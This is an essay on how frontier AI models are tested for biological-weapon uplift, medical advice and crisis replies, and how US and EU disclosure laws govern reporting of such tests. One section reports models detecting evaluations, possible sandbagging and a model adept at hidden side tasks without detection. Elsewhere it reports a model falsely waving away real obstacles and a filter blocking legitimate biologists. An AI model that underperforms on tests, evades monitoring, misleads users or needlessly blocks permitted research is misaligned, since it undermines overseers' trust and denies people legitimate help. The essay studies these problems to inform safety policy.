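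OpenAI has started testing for scientific skill as well as knowledge. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results for the test. A model cannot have memorized unpublished results, but with only 21 of them, a couple of lucky guesses would noticeably change the score.

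### Expert red-teaming

A list of questions covers only some of the points at which a plan to cause an outbreak can fail, so developers ask specialists to work through whole scenarios with the model and judge how much it contributed. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic recruited experts in chemical and biological defense, virology and biosecurity. They generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version, from which the company had removed the safeguards.

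The experts rated uplift on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for rare insights that few people in the world could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third chemist gave it 0. When experts disagree this much about the same model, the overall rating depends heavily on whom the company invited. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4.

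This method has no comparison group, because nobody attempts the same scenario without the model. The experts estimate how much the model helped them, and they already know a good deal. But they can notice errors that a benchmark would miss. Mythos 5.1 made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, gave dose figures that turned out to be guesses, and told users that real obstacles were not a problem until they challenged it. Experts tended to catch these errors, while less knowledgeable users carried them forward. The same flaws would be worrying in a chatbot that gives medical advice.

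Developers can study dangerous skills without asking anybody to plan an attack. Anthropic and a partner, Frontier Design Group, gave five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell which reports came from the plant-disease specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. That suggests the model closed much of the gap in expertise, although five teams is a very small sample.

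Anthropic ran a similar exercise on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, using a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria. According to results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The blogger agrees but asks what higher number would have changed the company's conclusion.

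In June, Anthropic described its CB-2 judgment on Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than those on earlier models, and thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Because the CB-2 threshold has no number, it gets harder to apply as each new model comes closer to it.

### Uplift trials

In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with a model and others with ordinary resources, usually the internet. Because researchers assign people to the groups at random, a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the model.

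Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices working at desks on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds, worked in one condition throughout. Participants with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert results, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes, which may have lowered their scores. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

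The models often did better alone than the novices did using them. Novices evidently do not use a model's full abilities, so a benchmark score can overstate what a person will achieve with it.

A trial in a real laboratory found a much smaller effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless stand-in. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The assessors did not know which group each person was in.

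Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but chance could plausibly explain the difference. A larger share of the group with models also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching.

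The trial does not rule out that the models made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to succeed, but so few people finished that the trial could detect only very large effects. If the models had doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have failed to detect it nearly two times in three.

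Smaller trials are far worse at this. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had samples as small as eight to ten people. Take a trial with five people in each group, and suppose that a model really doubles the chance of success from 20% to 40%:

- On average, two people with the model would succeed and one without it.
- By the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, the result would count as significant only if four or five people with the model succeeded and nobody else did, or if all five with the model succeeded and just one person without it.
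- This would happen in about 3% of such trials.
- In about 36% of them, the group with the model would do no better than the other group, or would do worse.

A developer could run this trial honestly, report "no significant uplift," and be wrong about a model that doubles a novice's chances.

The laboratory trial also predates newer models. It ended in August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models make fewer errors with biological sequences and people are learning to use them better. On the other hand, participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. The trial is best read as strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about later models.

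### Tests of safeguards

Tests of a model's abilities are most useful with its safeguards off. Safeguard tests show what a user of the released product could get, and developers usually compare the new product with their previous one. Human experts would not be a useful comparison for safeguard tests, because the desired result is a refusal.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why the exact version tested matters. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the model. Some lacked the external filters that screen conversations about biology, one had no biological safeguards, and others had the full protections of the released product. SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models. But an early variant without the external filters rarely refused requests in a test on evading DNA screening, whereas the equivalent variant of the previous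 model had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full protections had refused throughout.

If SecureBio had tested only the full product, it would have found nothing wrong. The model itself had largely stopped refusing, but the external filters hid this. A user who got past the filters would have met little further resistance. The test led to a repair before release, which cannot be said of most benchmark scores.

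The number of requests a safeguard blocks is harder to interpret. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the widely available version of Mythos 5, it blocked almost all biology queries because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the drop comes from harmless research that is no longer blocked, but a weaker filter could produce the same figure. An official would need to know how many dangerous requests got through, which takes a separate test in which people try to defeat the filter.

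### Medical advice

A high score is a warning sign in biological testing but desirable in medical testing. HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known test of how well models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging the reply to each one, 48,562 in total. A criterion might award points for sending a user with stroke symptoms to an emergency department, or deduct them for false reassurance. Another model applies the criteria, and the score is the share of available points that the reply earns. OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, while its older GPT-4o scored 32%.

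HealthBench covers much more of what a good doctor does than a multiple-choice exam does. But its main score is an average, and the public's safety depends on the worst replies. A model could lose points by omitting useful details or by occasionally telling somebody to ignore chest pain, and the average does not show which.

Developers still use HealthBench. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives results for HealthBench and for HealthBench Professional, a successor aimed at clinicians' work, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on HealthBench. Anthropic lists both tests under the model's capabilities, not its safeguards. If a law requires only "safety-test results", a health department might therefore receive the company's virology scores but not its results on how well the model answers patients.

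Neither benchmark tests what people do with a model's advice. Bean and colleagues tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

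When tested without human users, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% on average. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some participants left out symptoms that the model needed, and others did not use its correct suggestions.

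These models are old now, and better ones might ask more follow-up questions. Still, both this trial and the desk study of biology found that people using a model often did worse than the model alone. A benchmark that tests only the model may therefore overstate the danger from weapons and the safety of medical use.

### Replies to users in crisis

People in a mental-health crisis may not say so plainly, which makes the right answer hard to define. McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinical experts rate how risky it would be to answer each of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. On the questions in between, where judgment matters most, the chatbots' answers did not follow the clinicians' ratings closely. The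 test used single questions, whereas a distressed person may talk to a chatbot for hours.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired reply in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The company deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so no model could satisfy all of them in every case.

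Developers have since moved toward longer tests. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra with simulated users who put pressure on the model as the conversation develops. Anthropic tests replies about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the mental-health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. Comparing a model with its predecessor can show that the new one is no worse, but showing that either is good for people in distress would require a comparison with a helpline or with no chatbot.

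### Models that may detect a test

Relying on any of these results means assuming that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which is becoming harder to believe. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

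A model that detects a biological test might refuse more often than it would with a real user, which would make its safeguards look better than they are. It might also hold back its abilities (sandbagging), which would make it look less capable. Scores on the tests for OpenAI's High biological threshold fell slightly with GPT-6.2, and thezvi worries that sandbagging could be part of the reason, though an ordinary regression would look the same.

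In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google looked for deliberate underperformance as part of its assessment of chemical and biological risk. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi found that the model was much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models, with mixed evidence on how much this mattered. He also complained that he often could not tell what the reported scores meant.

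One way developers can check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests, is to review how the model behaves in everyday use inside the company. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. That is some reassurance, but the model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection.

### Which results could justify a threshold decision

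A high score on a dangerous task is usually better evidence about a model's ability than a low one. A model cannot consistently answer difficult virology questions without the relevant knowledge, unless the answers have leaked. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers used an unfinished version, gave it too little time, or counted its refusals as failures. On one of their virology tasks, Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero, so a model that had the knowledge but refused to answer would have appeared to lack it. For this reason, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of its model on several tests, though even that version occasionally refused.

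Results far above the expert average, obtained with safeguards off, can therefore justify adding precautions, even though they do not prove that a novice could make a weapon. Companies already act on this basis. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 without definitive evidence that it met the definition. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that its recent models meet CB-1, but it protects them as if they did. The precautions have a downside, since Fable 5's filters blocked legitimate biologists, but the company can reverse this later.

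Removing precautions would require better evidence than Hong and colleagues' laboratory result, because their trial could not rule out a substantial effect and the models it tested are out of date. A convincing trial would use the current model without safeguards and enough participants to detect a modest effect, and those participants would have learned to get the most out of the model. A small trial that found no significant difference would not be enough, nor would a modest median rating from an invited panel.

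Success in safeguard tests can justify releasing a model but, as under section 3(k) of Biden's order, not placing it below a capability threshold.

No comparable threshold exists for medical and mental-health advice. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google's framework covered weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation in late 2025. A model's HealthBench score could fall by half without crossing a threshold in any of these categories. If a government wanted to set a threshold for health advice, the best basis would be a trial in which members of the public use the finished product, since it would measure whether people make better or worse decisions about their health.

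## What developers must hand over, and to whom

A developer that has run a biological uplift trial has the score, the protocol, the counts for each group, the participants' conversations with the model, and its own interpretation of the result. Disclosure laws differ in how much of this the developer must hand over and who may read it.

To compare them, suppose the developer from the earlier example begins training on March 1 and releases its model on September 1 in 2028, when all three state laws will be fully in force. In June and July the company gives 100 novices the model with its safeguards off and another 100 only the internet. Everyone attempts a harmless laboratory exercise that resembles producing a virus. Twenty-four people with the model succeed, compared with 14 without it, and most of the difference arises at one step where people using only the internet tend to get stuck. The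 company decides that this moderate result falls below its threshold for stronger precautions, but it tightens its filters anyway and releases the model.

### Full results and summaries

The company could honestly report that in this trial the model raised novices' success rate from 14% to 24%, or about 1.7 times. It could also honestly report that the trial found no statistically significant uplift, because the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.9 to 3.1, which includes 1, or no effect. An official who read only the first summary might call the company the same day, but would probably file the second without following up if that were the only one they read.

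An official with the full results could see both facts, and could also see that the trial was too small to rule out a tripling. She could check whether the safeguards were off and ask a virologist about the step where the model helped. But full results are useful only to a reader who understands them, and they do more damage if stolen.

### What the 2023 order asked for

Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) of Biden's order required companies to provide the results of relevant red-team tests, rather than summaries, and to describe the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives, such as mitigations that improved performance on those tests. The imagined trial would have counted, since one of the interim subjects for testing was lowering the barrier to biological weapons.

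*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that the order did not specify exactly what the reports must contain or in what form, so one company might have sent a data set and another a paragraph. Commerce's proposed rule partly made up for this by letting BIS ask follow-up questions. Officials could therefore have had the trial's results by August 28, but the public and rival companies would have learned nothing.

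The voluntary federal scheme that replaced the order gives officials access to the model, so they can run their own tests without relying on the company's account.

### The European model report

The EU AI Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a provider that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a model report that includes:

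- a description of the model, how the provider developed it and how people are likely to use it
- the provider's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, with its safety margins and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the results of its risk evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each
- reports by independent outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none

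The provider gives the AI Office the report by the time the model reaches the European market, with no redactions except those required by national-security law. If the office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim version first and finish the report within 15 business days. In the example, the office would have the company's reasons for going ahead on September 1 and the complete report by September 22.

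The company would have to explain why an increase from 14 to 24 successes is acceptable and what evidence would change that judgment, such as a larger trial that found the same effect. No American law requires this explanation. Five conversations from a trial with 100 users would not show much, but the office can ask for more.

The public receives much less. A signatory publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. California requires a public report by the day of release, so Europeans may well learn of the trial from the company's California report.

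### California's public report and confidential summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates a public and a confidential channel for disclosure. By the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer must publish its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but this requirement does not cover safety tests.

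Large frontier developers must also disclose summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under their own safety frameworks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include all of this in the system card they would have published anyway.

The hypothetical trial belongs in this report if the company ran it as part of its framework. The statute sets no minimum for the summary, so "no statistically significant uplift" might be enough. Writing "no uplift" would be riskier, because the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a company can defend a statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

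A company could also use the definition of catastrophic risk to justify leaving out a result. The definition covers "expert-level assistance" with a weapon and excludes information already available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A company might argue that getting a novice past one difficult step is neither expert-level nor new. That argument is relevant to how worrying the result is, but it is a poor reason for omitting the result, since the company must summarize the assessment whatever it found.

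The confidential summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, quarterly unless they choose another reasonable schedule, cover only catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models. A trial of what outsiders could do with the released product does not clearly belong in them. The office might therefore learn of the trial from the company's website on September 1, at the same time as the public.

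The office must also restrict the quarterly summaries to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly lets it forward reports of critical safety incidents to state agencies and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries.

### New York and Illinois

New York's public report has the same contents as California's, but its confidential channel differs. According to the final text from the New York State Senate, developers send their internal-use summaries to an office within the Department of Financial Services. The office must agree to any schedule other than quarterly and may pass the summaries to other government bodies, so a health department could see one. New York also requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, whereas California asks only how the company approaches each one.

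Illinois also requires an annual outside audit and machine-readable public summaries. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company published and any other material reasonably necessary for the work, which could include the full trial record. The company may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. It cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

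Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the state receives full audit reports, but under the text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, the company sends officials the redacted copy, and the same limits apply if they ask to see more. The auditor could therefore know more about the trial than the state does, but its job is to judge whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, not whether 24 successes are too many.

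The table shows what each audience would learn about the imagined trial.

| Regime | Officials | The public and rival companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, with Commerce's proposed rule | results, by August 28 if BIS asks on July 29 | nothing |
| EU Code of Practice | reasons for release on September 1, full report by September 22 | a summary, if the code requires one |
| California's SB 53 | the public summary, by September 1 | the same summary |
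| New York's RAISE Act | the public summary, by September 1 | the same summary |
| Illinois's act | the public summary, by September 1, then a redacted audit report | the same documents |

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Companies worry most about publishing their training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* describes a separate California law, in force since January 2026, that requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data under 12 headings. The law does not define how detailed the summary must be. Developers object that detailed disclosures could reveal their training methods to rivals.

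An uplift result reveals much less, because knowing that 24 novices succeeded does not help a competitor build anything. The full write-up is more sensitive because it might explain how the company removed the model's refusals for the test or which biology software it connected to the model, and a rival could copy both.

The biologically dangerous part of the record is the step at which the model helped, because publishing it would show an attacker where the model is worth using. But a rival's safety team could use the same information to check its own model at that step, and a health agency could ask whether suppliers should watch for particular orders. This is the best argument for a confidential channel, but SB 53's was not designed for this kind of finding.

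All three states let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But a company that has to provide only a summary can leave out a step without redacting anything, so readers cannot know that anything is missing.

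Freedom-of-information laws could let anyone obtain filings that were meant to be confidential. The three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, and California legislators justified the exemption by arguing that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. New York's exemption refers to the section on public reports, although the duty to send the summaries is in the next section. That looks like a drafting error, but someone seeking the records could try to exploit it.

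Biden's order relied on the stricter secrecy of the Defense Production Act, under which an official who willfully discloses protected information risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The federal freedom-of-information law also exempts records that another statute keeps secret. These rules work well for keeping dangerous biological information secret, but they would also have kept the public from learning that a company's trial was badly designed.

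### Free-speech objections

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. American courts are fairly lenient about rules that require businesses to publish purely factual and uncontroversial information, and much stricter about rules that require them to state opinions.

In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against parts of two state laws on these grounds. One required social media companies to report how they moderated content such as hate speech and misinformation. X Corp. had sued, and in February 2025 California settled by agreeing not to enforce those provisions. The other required online services to assess the risks their designs posed to children and give the assessments to state officials on request. The court found this requirement probably unconstitutional even though the public would not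 have seen the assessments, so confidential filing does not by itself overcome the objection.

xAI brought a similar challenge to California's training-data law in December 2025, arguing that it compelled speech and took the company's trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. The Trump administration has taken up the argument too. Its December 2025 order on state AI laws told the Commerce Department to identify those that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

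SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts and judgments. A release date is a fact, but whether a moderate uplift result amounts to a catastrophic risk is a judgment, and a challenger would compare the required summary to the assessments about children. California could reasonably reply that companies summarize assessments they made under frameworks they wrote themselves, and that the law does not prescribe a conclusion. The counts from the trial are facts, so a duty to disclose the results themselves might be easier to defend than a duty to summarize the company's opinion of them, though it would raise harder questions about trade secrets.

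### A design for sharing with governments and rivals

None of the American regimes shares a company's confidential findings with other developers. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a scheme that would. Only governments would receive information about development, such as upcoming training runs, data and current applications. Governments, participating developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, harms and mitigations. A developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own, which would give companies a reason to join and prevent free-riding.

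An appendix applies the scheme to biology. Only governments would receive a list of all biology-related training data and the methods used to strengthen particular biological abilities. All three groups would receive the methods and results of biological-risk tests, including evidence of how much a model improves on existing methods that do not use AI. They would also receive descriptions of the dangerous material left out of training, the filters against misuse, and the checks on customers who want access to sensitive abilities.

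The imagined trial fits two categories with different recipients. Its results would go to rivals and independent experts because it tests uplift, but it also matches an item on the list for governments only because it tests laboratory procedure and tacit knowledge. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and do not draw a precise line. A sensible division would share the size of the effect widely and disclose the step at which it arose only to governments.

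They also expect companies to hold back for fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or competitors who stay out. Their remedies include:

- reports to other developers that omit the company's name, although they concede that readers may guess it from the tests
- deposits that developers pay in advance and get back as they take part in good faith
- legal protection for companies against liability arising from what they report
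- penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with independent auditors to help detect it

The scheme does not specify when companies must report. They might report a fixed number of days before release or whenever a model crosses a capability threshold, and the timing could differ for governments and rivals. Rivals who heard about the trial in July could check their own models before September, but under the state laws they would have to wait for the public summary.

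Kolt and colleagues would require government recipients to be able to keep sensitive information secure, understand it and act on it impartially, and they suggest that biosecurity agencies might be best suited to review biological findings. California and Illinois instead direct confidential filings to emergency-management agencies, and New York directs them to a financial regulator. These offices can hire or consult biologists, but none of the three statutes requires a public health official to read any filing about a virology trial.

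### What companies have filed so far

Developers' reporting was uneven before the laws took effect. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks before publishing its model card, and xAI released Grok 4 more than a month before publishing one. California's legislators found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. SB 53 made late reporting a violation but did much less about reports with little detail. A California Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

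ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply while announcing that it does essentially nothing about these risks, and could abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy. ARI considered New York's bill a better model because it then required reasonable safeguards, but the final version replaced that requirement with disclosure. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI says that over the past two years all three leading companies have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them.

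John Bailey takes a more favorable view in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation. He considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Both arguments can be right. A report with little detail is still a public statement that the attorney general can hold against the company, but it will not help an official judge a virology result.

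In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the first public dispute over compliance began when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework promised for models with high cyber ability. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. An outsider could make the accusation because OpenAI had published its framework, but the framework's loose wording left the company room to dispute it.

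California's Office of Emergency Services had no official reporting system when the duties began and was offering contact details in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers.

Some 2026 system cards go well beyond the legal minimum. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 included a dissenting expert's rating of the model's help as zero, and the errors that less knowledgeable users failed to catch. The statute would have allowed Anthropic to leave out both. By contrast, the blogger thezvi often could not tell what the scores in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon meant. Such comparisons show how readable a report is but not whether it is complete, because outsiders do not know which tests the company left out.

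Officials will not fill that gap soon. California's first annual report on the scheme is due on January 1, 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. All three reports will cover critical safety incidents in anonymized form, and California's statute does not require its report to include the quarterly summaries. Employees may be a better source. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical risks if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law. The attorney general must begin publishing anonymized counts of such reports in 2027.

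The clearest evidence of missing reports concerns incident reporting in Europe. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about which incidents the Act covers, so the silence may have been lawful.

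California has the same wording problem. A November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors lists questions the state still has to settle, including how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be. Until the state settles that, a company with a moderate uplift result can decide how much of the trial to describe.

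## Whether a duty to disclose results discourages testing

A company that worries about how a test will look in a public report can choose not to run it. Biden's order asked for the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted" on biological weapons and the other interim subjects, but the reporting section of the White House text did not require companies to do any. Another section told NIST to write guidelines to help developers test. A developer that had run no tests could therefore have sent no results without breaking a rule.

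### A worked example

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw with probability 0.1, such as a gap in its filters that lets users get detailed help with culturing a virus. A test that would reveal the flaw costs $2 million. Finding and fixing the flaw before release saves the developer $X million in costs from accidents, lawsuits and later repairs. Having to disclose the flaw delays the release, which costs the developer $50 million.

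- Without a duty to disclose, the expected gain from testing is 0.1 × X − 2, so the developer tests if X exceeds 20.
- With the duty, the expected gain is 0.1 × (X − 50) − 2, so it tests only if X exceeds 70.

A company for which X is 40 tests its model if it has no duty to disclose the results, fixes any flaw it finds and tells nobody, but under the duty it releases the model untested. Officials learn nothing in either case, but under the duty any flaw stays in the product. The duty works as intended for companies with an X above 70, which test anyway and now have to report the results. It makes no difference to companies with an X below 20.

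X includes only the company's own losses. If the flaw would cost the public $500 million, a $2 million test is worth $50 million to society on average, but a company with an X of 40 would still skip it under the duty.

The example assumes that the test is always right, that the developer knows the chance of a flaw, that disclosure is just as costly after a repair, and that nobody penalizes an untested release. The table drops these assumptions one at a time and also shows what happens if the test is almost free.

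| Change to the example | Without the duty, tests if X exceeds | With the duty, tests if X exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 70 |
| the test is almost free | 0 | 50 |
| the developer thinks the chance of a flaw is only 0.02 | 100 | 150 |
| the test finds only half of all flaws | 40 | 90 |
| the test gives a false alarm for 10% of sound models, and each one it has to disclose causes the full delay | 20 | 115 |
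| disclosing a flaw that the company has fixed costs $10 million | 20 | 30 |
| releasing an untested model costs the company $5 million | any value | 20 |

Making tests cheaper helps only partly, because it doesn't reduce the cost of the delay. An optimistic developer may skip the test even without a duty to disclose. A $5 million penalty for releasing an untested model offsets the duty's effect on the incentive to test, because disclosure also costs the developer $5 million on average (a 10% chance of losing $50 million).

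The example also assumes that the company obeys the law. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far below the cost of the delay, so a company that cared only about money would run the test and conceal the flaw. Concealment is riskier than the fine alone would make it, though, because a whistleblower could expose the flaw and the company could lose customers' trust.

A company could also choose to run a weak test. A trial with five people in each group, as calculated earlier, would detect a doubling of novices' success only about 3% of the time. Running that trial instead of a good one would cut the average cost of disclosure from $5 million to $150,000, and the company could truthfully say that it had tested. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what to test. Raising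 the standard for a pass can improve the information that reaches buyers.

The $50 million figure for delay may be too high for Biden's order, which kept test results confidential and gave the Commerce Department no power to hold back a model. The figure is more plausible where findings become public or officials can stop a release.

### The argument in economics

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached what they called a paradoxical conclusion, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show how a duty to disclose can reduce testing in a model where each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product does.

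A duty to disclose test results makes testing less attractive, because firms that test must publish bad results and firms that don't test lose fewer sales. When disclosure is voluntary, customers suspect that a silent firm may be hiding something, so they expect worse than average harm and buy less. A duty to disclose removes that suspicion, because customers conclude that a silent firm never tested and expect only average harm.

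Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, but they could not find simple conditions for telling which. Under a duty, customers learn everything the firms know, while under voluntary disclosure firms know more but publish only the good news. Polinsky and Shavell also show that the difference disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then no longer need to know the risk, and the firm still has a reason to find out.

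That result has some bearing on Europe, whose revised Product Liability Directive covers software and does not require proof of fault. But *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), an economic model of AI regulation, notes that a claimant must still show a defect, damage and causation. Someone infected in an outbreak would struggle to trace the outbreak to a particular chatbot's answer.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favorable to disclosure duties. He finds that sellers who may keep silent have too much incentive to gather information, and that requiring them to disclose it is desirable. On this view, a duty that discourages some tests can prevent wasteful testing. That is less reassuring when the people who benefit from a test are not part of the sale, as with pathogen risks.

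### Silence as bad news

An older argument suggests that companies will test and publish without being told to. Grossman's (1981) *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* describes a seller of boxes of apples who may stay silent but cannot lie. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. A seller with three apples does better by saying "at least three" than by saying nothing, so buyers conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. Milgrom's (1981) *Good News and Bad News* likewise finds that buyers assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavorable.

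Officials could reasonably treat a developer's silence about virology as a sign that it had failed the test only if they knew it had run one. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. But as Polinsky and Shavell point out, when some companies have never tested, a company with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In the experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information disclosed it only when it was favorable. Without repeated feedback, many of the participants they were reporting to were not skeptical enough when nothing was disclosed. An official who reads a company's filings every quarter would get that feedback only by finding out later what the company had left out.

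Customers put little pressure on developers to disclose test results when the danger is a biological weapon. A chatbot is no less useful for writing emails if it could also help a terrorist, so missing virology results will hardly affect sales. Missing results on medical advice might worry customers more, because they would bear the harm themselves.

### What happened with clinical trials

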